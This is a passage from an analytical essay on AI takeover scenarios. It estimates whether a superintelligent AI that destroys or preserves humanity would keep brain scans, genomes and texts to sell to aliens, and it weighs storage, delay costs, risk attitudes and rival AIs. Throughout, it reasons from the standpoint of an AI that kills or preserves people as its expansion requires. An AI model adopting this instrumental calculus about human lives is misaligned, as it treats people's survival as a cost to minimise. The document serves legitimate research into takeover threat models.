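| Share of the maximum that the AI obtains | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| Price as a share of the AI's holdings | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 million |
| Price in stars | 1 | 1 million | 50 billion |

These inputs are guesses. The middle figure in the first row is Christiano's lower limit for humans. The second row allows for Soares's objection, and the third for copying, substitutes and free-riding. If the buyer's territory is ten times the size of the AI's, the price is ten times as large a share of the AI's holdings.

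The middle price is ten times Christiano's trillionth, but an AI that calculates expected value should use the average price instead. If the AI thinks the price is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between the low and high estimates, the average is about 1 in 50 million. That is 2,000 times the middle price, because rare generous buyers contribute nearly all of the average. The average is therefore only as reliable as the high estimate. If the highest plausible price is a hundred times lower, the average falls by a factor of about 80.

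## What it costs to make and keep the records

To sell human records, the AI has to make them, store them until contact, and have a copy at the border when a buyer appears. Making them accounts for most of the resources it gives up, because it may have to delay its expansion while it gathers and scans people, and it never recovers the territory it loses by starting late. Once it has the records, keeping them takes almost no resources. The resources needed for storage and delivery are the easiest to estimate, because people have already built small versions of some of the technology.

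### How much data one person takes up

A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. Scientists make one by preserving the brain chemically, cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick, imaging every slice with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The process destroys the brain. By 2025 scientists had mapped the whole brains of adult fruit flies, which have about 140,000 neurons, but only tiny pieces of mouse and human brain.

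*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates what the same process would require for a human. Dividing a brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide gives about 1.2 × 10^21 cubes. At two bytes per cube, the images take up 2.4 billion terabytes, or about 15% of the world's digital storage in 2025. Existing compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of 128, to about 19 million terabytes, without making the neurons harder to trace.

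A finished list of connections would be much smaller. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts it at 100 terabytes per brain. The paper also reports that researchers have stored data in DNA at a density of 6 × 10^20 bits per gram. In theory, a diamond that used two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros could hold about 80 times as much per gram. Multiplying the mass needed for one brain by eight billion people gives the approximate mass of a complete archive.

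| What the AI stores | Data per person | Everyone, in DNA | Everyone, in diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of connections | 100 terabytes | 11 kilograms | 130 grams |
| Compressed images | 19 exabytes | 2,000 tonnes | 24 tonnes |
| Compressed images with 30 molecular labels | 560 exabytes | 60,000 tonnes | 720 tonnes |
| Uncompressed images | 2.4 zettabytes | 260,000 tonnes | 3,100 tonnes |

Which row of the table applies depends on how much detail a buyer needs to restore a person, and nobody knows this yet. Electron microscopes show the shapes of neurons but very little about the molecules that determine how a neuron responds. Zanichelli and colleagues say that which of these details a faithful copy needs is an open question, and they recommend that early whole-brain projects keep the images as well as the finished map. The AI has the same reason to keep the images. It could also leave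 tracing the neurons to the buyer, which would save a lot of work. People have fully checked the tracings of only about 100 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in one well-known sample of human brain.

Even the largest archive in the table weighs about as much as the cargo of one big oil tanker. The DNA experiment stored only 5.27 megabits, less than a megabyte, so it is far from proving that the method works at this scale. But even if the AI's storage were a million times heavier than DNA for the same data, the compressed images would weigh 2 billion tonnes, less than a hundred-billionth of the mass of Mercury. An AI that put a 10,000-tonne archive in orbit around every star it owned would use about 1 part in 10^23 of its matter.

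### Keeping the records for a billion years

No single copy is likely to last until contact, so the AI would need several, far enough apart that one accident can't destroy them all. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of being lost in any century, and the AI replaces lost copies from the survivors. With ten copies, the chance of losing all of them in the same century is 1 in 10 billion. A billion years is ten million centuries, so the chance of losing everything in that time is about 1 in 1,000. An eleventh copy lowers it to about 1 in 10,000.

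Each extra copy therefore lets the archive last ten times as long at the same risk. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) generalizes this by proving that an archive has some chance of surviving forever if the number of copies grows in proportion to the logarithm of the elapsed time. The proof assumes that copies fail independently, which is doubtful. A war, a flaw in the storage design or a change in the AI's own goals could eliminate every copy at once, and adding more copies of the same kind would not help.

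The AI must also correct small errors before they accumulate. Suppose each bit has a 1 in a million chance of flipping in a century, and every century the AI compares five copies and resets them all to the majority value. A bit becomes permanently wrong only if at least three copies flip in the same century, which has a chance of about 1 in 10^17. After a billion years, roughly one bit in ten billion would be wrong. Engineers have more efficient methods than keeping five copies, but even this crude one only multiplies the tiny amount of resources needed by five.

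Maintaining the records also takes energy and some protection. If the AI set aside an entire star, it would give up 1 part in 100 quadrillion of a territory with a million galaxies. That equals the lowest price in the earlier estimates, so a very pessimistic AI would want to use less than a star. It easily could, since it would be maintaining a few thousand tonnes of mostly stationary material.

### Getting a copy to the border

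The AI will meet aliens hundreds of millions of light-years from Earth, so it needs a copy of the records there. It could put them on its ships or transmit them later.

Armstrong and Sandberg describe ships that would carry a 30-gram machine able to build copies of itself from local material. The nuclear fusion version weighs 15 tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel for slowing down, and travels at 80% of the speed of light. Sending two ships to each of the 760 million galaxies within range would take six hours of the Sun's total output, if collectors around the Sun captured a third of that output and the launchers lost half of the energy they received.

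The full archive would be far too heavy for these first ships. If each ship carried 2,000 tonnes of DNA, the launches would need about 46,000 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours. An AI that delayed the launches to collect that much energy would lose a noticeable amount of territory. A simple list of connections stored in diamond would be light enough to carry, but would still increase the launch energy about fivefold.

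However, the AI could settle its galaxies first and send the records afterwards, because nobody will want to buy them for a very long time. It also doesn't need to send a separate archive from Earth to every galaxy, since settlers who receive one can copy it using local material and pass it on. By a rough calculation, launching two 2,000-tonne archives on fusion ships would take half an hour of the Sun's energy output.

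Transmitting the records is faster than shipping them. If the border is 500 million light-years away and ships travel at half the speed of light, they take about a billion years to get there, while a radio or laser signal takes half as long. The AI could send the signal up to 500 million years after the ships leave and it would still arrive first. Transmitting the compressed images over 100 million years requires about 380 terabits per second. Google has reported moving data more than 30 times as fast inside its data centres, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

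A signal sent between galaxies would be extremely faint by the time it arrived, so the AI would probably relay it through settlements a few million light-years apart. Ord calculates that hundreds of round-trip messages could pass between neighbouring groups of galaxies before cosmic expansion separates them. The AI should send the records without waiting for an order, because a request from a border 500 million light-years away would take a billion years to answer, and by then the buyer might no longer want them.

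Shipping looks like the safer choice, because it uses the same technology that the AI needs in order to expand. Armstrong and Sandberg name the density of intergalactic dust as one of the weakest points in their plan. If the dust were dense enough to destroy the archive ships, it would also destroy most of the settlers' ships, so there would be no border and nobody to sell to.

### What a late start costs

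Most of the figures other writers have published are about letting people live. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from the time it saved by letting its industry wreck the climate. He thinks keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year, though people who expect AI to advance extremely fast should expect a delay of hours or days.

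Greenblatt reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's notes. He also thinks the AI would lose the most from the delay, and that keeping people physically alive would probably delay it by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, using well under a billionth of its resources. Keeping them only as uploads, meaning scans that a computer runs, might use about a trillionth or even less. Stored scans that nobody runs should take even fewer resources to keep, but the AI has to make them in the same way.

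These are all guesses, but it isn't hard to calculate what a given delay would cost. Suppose the AI and a neighbour expand towards each other at the same speed and would meet after a time T. If the AI starts late by a time d, the neighbour covers some of the ground that the AI would have taken, and the two meet d/2 later than they otherwise would. By then the AI has been expanding for T − d/2, so its border is closer to home by a fraction d/(2T). Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, so for a short delay the fraction of volume lost is three times as large:

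share of territory lost ≈ 1.5 × d/T

This ignores the expansion of space and assumes that the AI has neighbours at similar distances on all sides. With a month's delay and a billion years until contact, the AI loses about 1 part in 8 billion.

An AI without neighbours loses territory only because cosmic expansion carries galaxies out of its reach. Ord calculates that the region we can affect shrinks by about 1 part in 5 billion each year, and that this proportion is nearly the same for slower travellers.

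| Delay | Share lost if neighbours arrive after a billion years | Share lost with no neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 240 billion | 1 in 1.8 trillion |
| 1 month | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 60 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 5 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 67 million | 1 in 500 million |

A month's delay can lose the AI more stars in an empty universe than in a crowded one, even though it loses a smaller share of the total. In a crowded universe, an AI with a million galaxies would lose about 12 million stars. In an empty one, by Ord's figures, about three galaxies a year move out of reach even at the speed of light, so a month's delay loses up to a quarter of a galaxy, or 25 billion stars. The AI has to accept the delay before it knows which kind of universe it is in, and it can make a sale only in a crowded one. This will matter a great deal to an AI that counts stars rather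 than shares.

The same calculation converts the published guesses into delays. If neighbours arrive after a billion years, losing a billionth of the territory corresponds to a delay of eight months, and losing a trillionth to six hours. With no neighbours, the delays are five years and about two days. Christiano's figure of a month is well within his own range. Greenblatt's trillionth for uploads looks optimistic if the AI's expansion really stops while it scans everyone, because the scanning would have to finish in six hours to two days. Scanning people requires gathering them, as moving them into shelters does, so it isn't clear why it should be a thousand times quicker.

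An AI that stored scans instead of keeping people alive wouldn't have to guard people to stop them from building a competing AI, though Christiano and Shulman both argue in the comments that guarding them would take few resources.

### How long the AI would have to wait

Today's equipment could not scan everyone in a month. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best electron microscopes, running continuously, image about 200 million points per second. At that rate, one microscope would need about 190,000 years to scan a human brain, and scanning eight billion brains in a month would take around 18 quadrillion microscopes.

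A superintelligence would presumably have much better scanners, but it might not need them straight away. Chemical preservation already comes before slicing, and it fixes the structure of the brain in place. The AI could preserve everybody's brain, move the brains somewhere safe, and scan them over the following decades while its ships were on their way. All human brains together would fit in a cube about 210 metres on each side. Lifting them off the Earth would take roughly as much energy as the sunlight that falls on the planet in three seconds, not counting the launch vehicles. (The people would be dead from the moment of preservation, as they would be after a destructive scan.)

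Preserved brains would also have an advantage over scans. If the AI later discovered that buyers cared about a molecule its scanners had missed, it could examine the brains for it, as long as it hadn't already sliced them all.

The delay that matters is how much later the AI's first ships leave, which can be much shorter than the time it spends scanning or preserving people. Suppose its industry doubles in size every month. If it permanently diverts 1% of its factories to building scanners or preservation equipment, the rest of its industry reaches any given size about 11 hours later. If the AI waits seven more months, the same factories make up less than 0.01% of its industry, and diverting them causes a delay of about five minutes. So the AI should wait to divert them until shortly before its growth makes the Earth deadly.

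If everyone is ready by then, the AI loses almost no time. If not, it must pause the most destructive part of its growth until it has reached everybody. The estimates of a month or less mainly refer to this pause.

How long the pause lasts depends partly on where the AI builds. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how to get the energy to launch ships without using the Earth. Starting with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, automated factories turn the planet into solar collectors, which power the mining of more material. Under their assumptions, this takes 31 years. An AI that followed their plan could scan people for three decades without delaying any launches. But 31 years is a long time for a superintelligence, and it would probably use the Earth's material as well if that let it leave much sooner.

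The AI could also stop before it had recorded everyone. People in remote places are much harder to gather than people in cities, so the last few per cent could take up a large part of the time. Their absence would matter to a buyer who wanted to rescue every victim, though a curious buyer might hardly notice it. The AI would keep going only as long as the extra people raised the expected payment by more than the value of the territory lost to the extra delay. For an AI that records most of humanity, a delay between a few hours and a year seems reasonable. If its neighbours arrive after a billion years, it would lose between about a trillionth and a 700-millionth of its territory, with a ten-billionth as a middle guess.

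### When rivals are racing

These estimates assume that a single AI controls the Earth. In the kind of war between AIs that Christiano fears, an AI that stops even briefly can lose an enormous amount, although the delay hardly changes what all the AIs together can eventually reach.

For example, suppose two equally strong AIs each double their industry every month and will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to the size of their industries. If one stops for a month to scan people, it ends up half as large as its rival and gets a third of the universe instead of half. It loses a third of what it would have owned, almost three billion times as much as an AI with no rival on Earth would lose from the same delay. Even a one-day delay would lose it about 1%. No plausible price for human records could make up for that loss.

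The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, or by letting one of them make the records and give copies to the others. Greenblatt lists an industrial race as an exception only if the AIs can't coordinate and any one of them would lose a substantial share by sparing people. AIs capable enough to take over seem able to reach such an agreement, since all of them would gain from it. But an AI that suspected its rival of cheating might not risk pausing for even an hour. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI will probably gain a decisive lead quickly. If he is right, the race would end before the AI had to decide about records, although many people might already have died in it.

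Redwood Research's notes mention two other exceptions: an AI that cares much more about the near future than the distant future, and one that would gain slightly from preserving people but never gets around to it. Greenblatt observes that people and organizations are bad at pursuing goals that need very few resources and matter very little, because each one takes some attention. He thinks an AI planning a huge industrial expansion might be better at this, and considers neglect plausible but unlikely. Neglect seems a more serious risk for records than he suggests it is for people in general, because the records' value depends on a customer who may not exist and won't arrive for a billion years. An AI considering millions of such investments might reject most of them without examining them closely.

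### Records that need no delay

The AI could get a great deal of information about people without scanning anyone, by copying the internet, digitized libraries, medical files and its own training text. All the data that the world's storage devices could hold in 2025 would weigh about 210 grams if stored in DNA at the density researchers have demonstrated. In diamond, it would weigh less than 3 grams, light enough to go on the first ships.

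These records take so few resources to make and keep that the AI should keep them if it sees almost any chance of a sale. They might satisfy a curious scientist, but they would not be enough to restore a person. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate why with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up, because the real memory was only in the writer's brain.

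Genomes fall in between. Uncompressed genomes for everyone alive would weigh less than a tenth of a gram in DNA storage, and the AI could take a small sample from each person much faster than it could scan a brain. It could also collect samples from people who had already died. A civilization that was sorry to lose the species might be satisfied with new humans grown from the genomes and taught from the texts, but one that wanted the victims back would still need brain scans.

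So the AI can decide separately about each kind of record. It can keep the texts using almost no resources, collect genomes with little delay, and then decide whether the buyers who insist on brain scans are worth a longer wait.

### Deleting the records later

The AI can delete records but can't scan people who no longer exist, so making records keeps its options open while it learns about its neighbours. It can use fewer resources by working in stages. Suppose that preserving everyone's brain takes 2 stars, and scanning the preserved brains takes another 8. Before scanning, the AI will learn whether it is likely to have customers. There is a 10% chance that customers will turn out to be likely, in which case the scans are worth 50 stars. If the AI had to commit to both steps in advance, it would spend 10 stars to gain 5 on average, so it would let people die unrecorded. If it can preserve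 the brains first and scan them only if customers are likely, it spends 2.8 stars on average to gain the same 5.

The real advantage is probably smaller than in this example, because gathering people comes first and likely causes most of the delay. If the AI later deletes the archive, it recovers a few thousand tonnes of storage material, but not the galaxies that moved out of reach while it was making the archive.

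## How the AI's attitude to resources changes the answer

Two AIs could agree on the chance of meeting aliens, the price the records would bring and the cost of keeping them, yet make opposite decisions about whether to keep them. One might want as many galaxies as it can get, while the other has nearly everything it wants after the first few. They could also differ in how much they care about the distant future, or in whether they act on small probabilities.

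### When every star counts the same

A paperclip maximizer that can turn any star into the same number of paperclips has resource-linear utility. The rule for keeping records applies unchanged to this AI, provided that the cost and the price are both measured in stars.

A trillionth of a million galaxies is about 100,000 stars, and a linear AI wants every one of them. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover applied this kind of accounting to individual people. The commenter guessed that a kilogram of matter could eventually perform at least 10^35 operations per second, and that a person needs 100 times their own weight in supporting material. Keeping one person alive for one second would then forgo as much computation as all of today's computers could do in about three billion years. By the same measure, a 2,000-tonne archive of everybody's compressed brain images would use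 as much matter as keeping 250 people alive.

If the AI has an even chance of meeting an alien customer, it loses about 12.5 billion stars on average by delaying a month. Nearly all of that average comes from the case in which it never meets one, where it loses up to 25 billion stars, compared with about 12 million if it does.

The average price estimated earlier, one 50-millionth of the AI's holdings, is only 2 billion stars. So even if a linear AI were certain to make a sale whenever it met aliens, it would refuse a month's delay and accept about two days at most. Records that don't delay its ships are a much better investment, because they use so little matter.

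### Whether slight concern leads to slight spending

An AI might also keep people, or records of them, because it cares about them a little. Greenblatt thinks that very weak concern could be enough to keep people alive, since this would take so few resources. Commenters on the notes argue about this at length.

One commenter called it a fallacy to infer that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05 buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to keeping humans. It would need another reason to spend a little on humans, such as a taste for variety or valuing each extra galaxy less than the last.

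Greenblatt replied that the shopper only slightly prefers apples to nothing. By caring slightly, he meant being willing to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. People often behave this way. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter agreed that this describes humans well, and also minds made up of several competing parts, but thought it fit poorly with an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for achieving results. Someone else found it hard to believe that a superintelligence would be so insensitive to amounts, because this would damage many of its other abilities.

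The first commenter also argued that weak concern may not survive a long plan. In the commenter's toy model, an AI chooses partly at random but is more likely to pick the options it prefers. Suppose it picks "preserve the Earth" 1 time in 100. If that takes only one decision, the Earth has a 1% chance of being preserved. If it takes five steps, and the AI can change its mind at each one, the chance falls to 1 in 10 billion.

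Another participant suggested that the AI might care about a vast number of things as much as it cares about humans. It would then have to split what it was willing to give among all of them, and the galaxies lost to a delay could easily exceed humanity's share. Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic during the discussion and ended up estimating about a 35% chance that an AI would care enough, for its own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive.

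The commenter is right that a linear AI that cares only about how matter ends up arranged wouldn't keep people alive out of concern for them, and Greenblatt accepts this. They disagree about whether training produces AIs like that, and neither has much evidence. The argument for selling records doesn't depend on who is right, because it doesn't require the AI to care about people. The dispute matters more for buyers, because the price estimates assume that richer civilizations would spend more on humans.

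### When extra stars matter less

An AI with bounded utility that is already close to its ceiling might still keep human records to sell, because using some of its stars to keep them would lower its utility very little, just as gaining more stars would raise it very little.

Suppose another star is worth only a millionth as much to the AI as its first star was. A 1 in 10 chance of receiving 50 stars is then worth 5 millionths as much as the first star, and the 2 stars it gives up to keep the records are worth 2 millionths. The AI should keep the records, as a linear AI should, because the lower value per star reduces the gain and the loss by the same factor. This holds whenever the number of stars received and the number given up are both too small to change what another star is worth to the AI.

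A ceiling can still matter because a star isn't worth the same in every future. The AI can sell records only if it has neighbours, and neighbours would leave it with perhaps a million galaxies instead of up to 20 billion. The payment would therefore arrive when the AI is relatively poor and values each star more. People similarly pay more for insurance than they expect to get back, because the money comes when they need it most.

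Let P be the chance of contact and q the chance of a sale given contact. Let x be the price and c the cost, both in stars. Suppose that a star is worth v to the AI if it has neighbours and w if it has none. Keeping the records is worthwhile if

P × q × x × v > P × c × v + (1 − P) × c × w

The left side is the expected value of the payment, and the right side is what the AI gives up, averaged over the futures with and without neighbours. For a linear AI, v and w are equal, and the condition becomes

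P × q × x > c

At the other extreme, an AI that had the whole reachable universe to itself might be so satisfied that another star would be worth almost nothing to it. Then w is negligible compared with v, the last term disappears, and P cancels:

q × x > c

This AI can ignore the possibility that it is alone, because in that case it wouldn't miss the resources it used on the records. Compared with a linear AI, it can accept a price lower by a factor of 1/P, where P is the chance of contact. The factor is 2 if the AI puts that chance at one half, and 25 if it puts it at 4%. The factor is smaller for AIs with less extreme attitudes to resources.

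This limit assumes that keeping the records uses the same number of stars whether or not the AI has neighbours, which is roughly true of storage but not of delay. For a one-half chance of contact, the table gives the payment that the AI must expect once it has met aliens (q × x, in stars).

| How the AI values its resources | Records that take 1,000 stars in any universe | Records that take a month's delay |
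|---|---|---|
| Each star is worth as much as the last | 2,000 | 25 billion |
| Each doubling is worth as much as the last | 1,000 | 13 million |
| Each doubling halves the distance to a ceiling | 1,000 | 12 million |

For records that require a delay, the AI's attitude to resources changes the required payment by a factor of about 2,000, far more than 1/P. Most of the stars lost to a delay are in the empty universe, where only an AI that values resources linearly would miss them much. Valuing each doubling of resources equally is enough to lower the required payment, even though that kind of utility has no ceiling.

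### When the ceiling is very low

The calculation changes if the AI's appetite fades over dollars instead of galaxies. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to be risk-averse in resources, which means preferring a safer option to a gamble with the same average payoff. The aim is to make it possible to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. The essay recommends a utility function of the form

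u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α is how sharply the value of money declines. With α at 0.01, the AI would take $40 for certain over a half chance of $100. It would even prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

Such an AI would spend very little on records. Suppose it is sure to meet aliens and has a 10% chance of selling to them. Spending c dollars multiplies its distance from the ceiling by e^(αc). The best that any payment can do is remove that distance, and there is a 90% chance that no payment comes. The records are therefore worth making only if

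0.9 × e^(αc) < 1

This gives a maximum of about $10.50, no matter how many galaxies the buyer offers. Forethought also considers an AI whose α is 10,000 times smaller, which behaves almost like a linear AI when gambling with $1,000. Its maximum would be about $105,000. Either AI might keep a copy of the texts it already has, but neither would scan eight billion people.

Forethought argues that a superintelligence might not reason its way out of such odd preferences. The preferences are consistent, so nobody can exploit the AI with a series of trades that each look good to it but together leave it poorer. Many kinds of risk-averse agent would accept a gamble they would otherwise refuse if they could repeat it often enough for luck to average out, but this kind refuses the whole series if it refuses each gamble on its own. These are good reasons to think the AI wouldn't be forced to change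 its preferences, although an AI able to rewrite itself might change them for other reasons.

### When almost nothing is at stake

Even an AI whose appetite lasts for galaxies may have very little to gain from a sale. Suppose that the value it gets from R galaxies is

R / (R + 1)

One galaxy gives the AI half of its maximum possible utility, and a million galaxies give it all but a millionth of that maximum. If it already has a million galaxies, a payment of a million stars raises its utility by 1 part in 100 quadrillion.

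A drawback measured in stars shrinks along with the payment, but other drawbacks do not. The most important is the risk of losing everything. A linear AI with a million galaxies would accept an extra 1 in 100 billion chance of losing them all in return for a million stars. The bounded AI would accept only a 1 in 100 quadrillion chance, a million times less. Selling records could easily be riskier than that, because the AI would have to open a channel to powerful strangers, who might learn something about its weaknesses from the records. An AI that disliked leaving loose ends, or wanted to keep its plans simple, might also delete the records for that reason alone.

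The same reasoning can favour keeping the records. As Shulman points out, the AI may not know how other powerful beings would react to humanity's destruction. If having the records made an attack by angry aliens even slightly less likely, a bounded AI would value that protection far more than any payment for them. Its decision therefore depends mainly on whether it thinks the records make it safer.

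### If the AI is impatient

An impatient AI discounts later payments. At a discount rate r, a payment after t years keeps a fraction e^(−rt) of its value. In Hanson's model, contact is between about 200 million and 2 billion years away, so even very small rates greatly reduce the payment's value.

| Value lost per year of waiting | Value left after 200 million years | Value left after a billion years |
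|---|---|---|
| 1 part in 10 billion | 98% | 90% |
| 1 part in a billion | 82% | 37% |
| 1 part in 100 million | 14% | 0.005% |
| 1 part in 10 million | 0.0000002% | less than 1 part in 10^43 |

Discounting also makes a late start less harmful, because the AI would have gained much of the lost territory only near the end of its expansion. To estimate this roughly, suppose that the AI values each star for every year it can use it, discounts future value by 1 part in 100 million a year, and will meet its neighbours after a billion years. A month's delay then loses it the equivalent of 500,000 stars today, instead of 12 million. Discounting therefore reduces the loss from delay only about 25-fold, but it reduces the value of the payment 22,000-fold, so the sale looks nearly 900 times worse than it does to a patient AI.

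The sale would be worthless to an AI that discounted future payments at an ordinary rate. Forethought uses 10% a year as an example when it converts the $394 into a daily wage of about 10 cents. At that rate, a payment loses half its value for about every seven years of delay.

Impatience is also a much bigger obstacle to selling records than to sparing people. Redwood Research's notes treat it as an exception when an AI would lose much more than 1 part in a million of what it values by waiting a month. An AI that discounts the future by 1 part in 100,000 a year would lose less than that, so if it cared slightly about people, it might well wait for them to reach shelters. But it would value a payment a billion years away at less than 1 part in 10^4,000 of the same payment today.

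Greenblatt observes that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less interest in a takeover whose benefits would come much later and people could more easily make deals for their cooperation. The AI in our scenario is therefore likely to be more patient than the average AI. This is weak evidence that it would wait for a sale, since seizing power may take patience over years or decades, while a sale requires patience over a billion years. The sale is plausible mainly for an AI that doesn't discount for time, such as one whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, whenever they come into existence.

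### If the AI ignores small probabilities

Someone who maximizes expected value might give up almost anything for a tiny chance of a big enough prize. Philosophers call this fanaticism. One way to avoid it is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. In 1777 the French naturalist Buffon suggested a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day.

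The usual defence of fanaticism is a chain of trades. Most of us would give up a guaranteed prize for a 99% chance of one a thousand times better. We could then keep repeating the trade. After 1,000 trades, the chance of winning anything is about 1 in 23,000, although each trade looked like an improvement. Anybody who refuses the final gamble has to say which trade was the mistake.

The chain would soon have to stop in the physical universe. Starting from a single star, seven of these trades would bring the prize to roughly the number of stars in all the galaxies that light from Earth could ever reach, and the chance of winning would still be 93%. The prize is therefore limited for a linear AI that cares only about those galaxies, so the strangest results of fanaticism don't arise. They could arise for an AI that thought physics might allow unlimited resources, but it would probably work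 on new physics instead of keeping human records.

The chance of a sale is also not especially small. A 55% chance of contact and a 36% chance of at least one willing buyer give a combined chance of about 1 in 5, before allowing for the difficulty of completing the exchange. The chance of a sale would fall below Buffon's limit only if fewer than 1 in 2,000 attempted sales succeeded. For an AI that puts the chance of contact at 4% and the chance of a buyer at 10%, it would fall below the limit if fewer than 1 in 40 succeeded, so a pessimistic AI that followed Buffon might well ignore the idea.

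The AI might also ignore only the chance of the best offers. Around 90% of the average price comes from the highest tenfold range of prices, but the price has only about a 1 in 11 chance of falling in that range. Even with the middle estimates for contact and buyers, the probability of a sale at one of those prices would be below Buffon's limit if fewer than about 1 in 200 attempts succeeded. The AI might then still expect a sale, but at a far lower average price.

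This shows a general weakness in ignoring small probabilities, which is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. We could describe every possible sale as a sale to one particular civilization in one particular century, and each of those has a negligible chance of happening. An AI that ignored each of them separately would conclude that a sale is impossible, however likely one is overall. The policy would also do badly across many decisions. An AI with a million unrelated chances, each with a 1 in 20,000 probability of success, would turn them all down, though about 50 would succeed. A capable AI would probably notice this and at least consider such chances together.

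*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how existing AI systems handle remote chances. The researchers asked 28 language models how much they would pay to play the St Petersburg game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 for heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the average winnings, because the prize doubles whenever the probability halves, so the average is infinite.

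Depending on a setting that controls how random the answers are, 25 or 26 of the 28 models named a finite amount, typically $10 or $20. People are similarly cautious. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, about the same number of models offered exactly the average payoff of $21. An agent that followed Buffon would have counted only the first 13 tosses and offered about $13. So most of the models gave full weight to prizes with around a 1 in a million chance, at least when the sum was easy. Huang and colleagues conclude that the caution in the original game may be superficial.

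### What current AI systems prefer

Experiments on today's models are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but they are the only measurements we have of how AIs value resources. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure amount or a half chance of 20 tokens, and varied the sure amount to find the point at which each model switched. That point rose from 7.6 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.5 for GPT-5.6, a value they count as perfectly neutral towards risk. They suspect that newer models are simply calculating the average payoff.

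This fits the results of *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), which compared models that reason before answering with ordinary conversational ones. The reasoning models chose more rationally and were less affected by the wording of the gamble. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* identifies training in mathematical reasoning as a key cause of the difference. If so, making AIs better at mathematics may also make them behave more like linear maximizers.

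Larger stakes complicate this. Mikaelson and colleagues also offered gambles that paid either half or one and a half times an average amount, which they increased from $10 to $10 million. Two smaller open models stayed close to neutral throughout. Four leading models became more cautious:

| Model | Share of the average payoff given up to avoid risk at $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0% | about 8% |
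| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

For comparison, someone who valued each doubling of money equally, and had no other money, would give up 13% in this gamble at any stakes. An AI that felt this way about galaxies would find records much more attractive than a linear AI would, because it would care far less about stars lost in an empty universe. But nobody knows whether the pattern continues from millions of dollars to millions of galaxies. The models may only be imitating human caution, or may have been trained to be careful with other people's money. The researchers didn't test tiny chances of extreme payoffs, and they warn that the models' choices could reflect either a dislike of risk or having less use for extra money.

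Developers may also change these attitudes deliberately. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model to choose cautiously when little was at stake, then offered it astronomically large prizes. The best training methods raised the rate at which it took the safe option from 2% to about 70%, but it still gambled in many of the cases where caution would matter most.

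Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, instead trained four models to match a written description of a risk-averse character, which included statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The training made the models more cautious, though some much more than others. As a side effect, it also strengthened all four models' preference for near-term rewards. That preference concerns periods much shorter than a billion years, but it suggests that training an AI to want less could also make it less patient. Either change would reduce its interest in selling records.

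These changes would also affect which AIs seize power. A risk-averse AI has less reason to gamble on a takeover when people are offering it a reliable income. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs what they want when this is safe and takes few resources, since refusing can needlessly turn them into adversaries. If developers do this, the AIs most likely to rebel will be those that are hard to satisfy. Caution wouldn't stop an AI that was almost certain to win, so bounded AIs could still take over. But linear utility is probably more common among AIs that seize power than among AIs in general, and a linear AI is the least willing to delay its ships to make a sale.

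## Putting the numbers together

The two cases below apply the rule for keeping records to an AI that values every star equally. Both are illustrations with round inputs, but each resembles a view that somebody could reasonably hold. The middle estimates are a 55% chance of contact and, if contact happens, a 36% chance of at least one willing buyer. If one attempted sale in five succeeds, the AI has a 4% chance of payment. The favourable case has the same total chance. The unfavourable case reflects the view that humanity is probably alone, that one civilization in a thousand would buy, and that all civilizations want the same things, so meeting several doesn't help.

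In both cases the AI will eventually hold 100,000 galaxies of 100 billion stars each, the low end of what Hanson and colleagues predict for an expanding civilization. A month's delay loses it about one ten-billionth of those stars, or a million.

| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of contact | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a willing buyer, given contact | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Chance that the sale completes, given a buyer | 0.5 | 0.1 |
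| Chance of payment | 0.04 | 0.000005 |
| Break-even price as a multiple of the cost | 25 | 200,000 |
| Break-even price if only storage counts | 50,000 tonnes of matter | 400 million tonnes of matter |
| Break-even price if the AI delays for a month | 25 million stars | Two galaxies |

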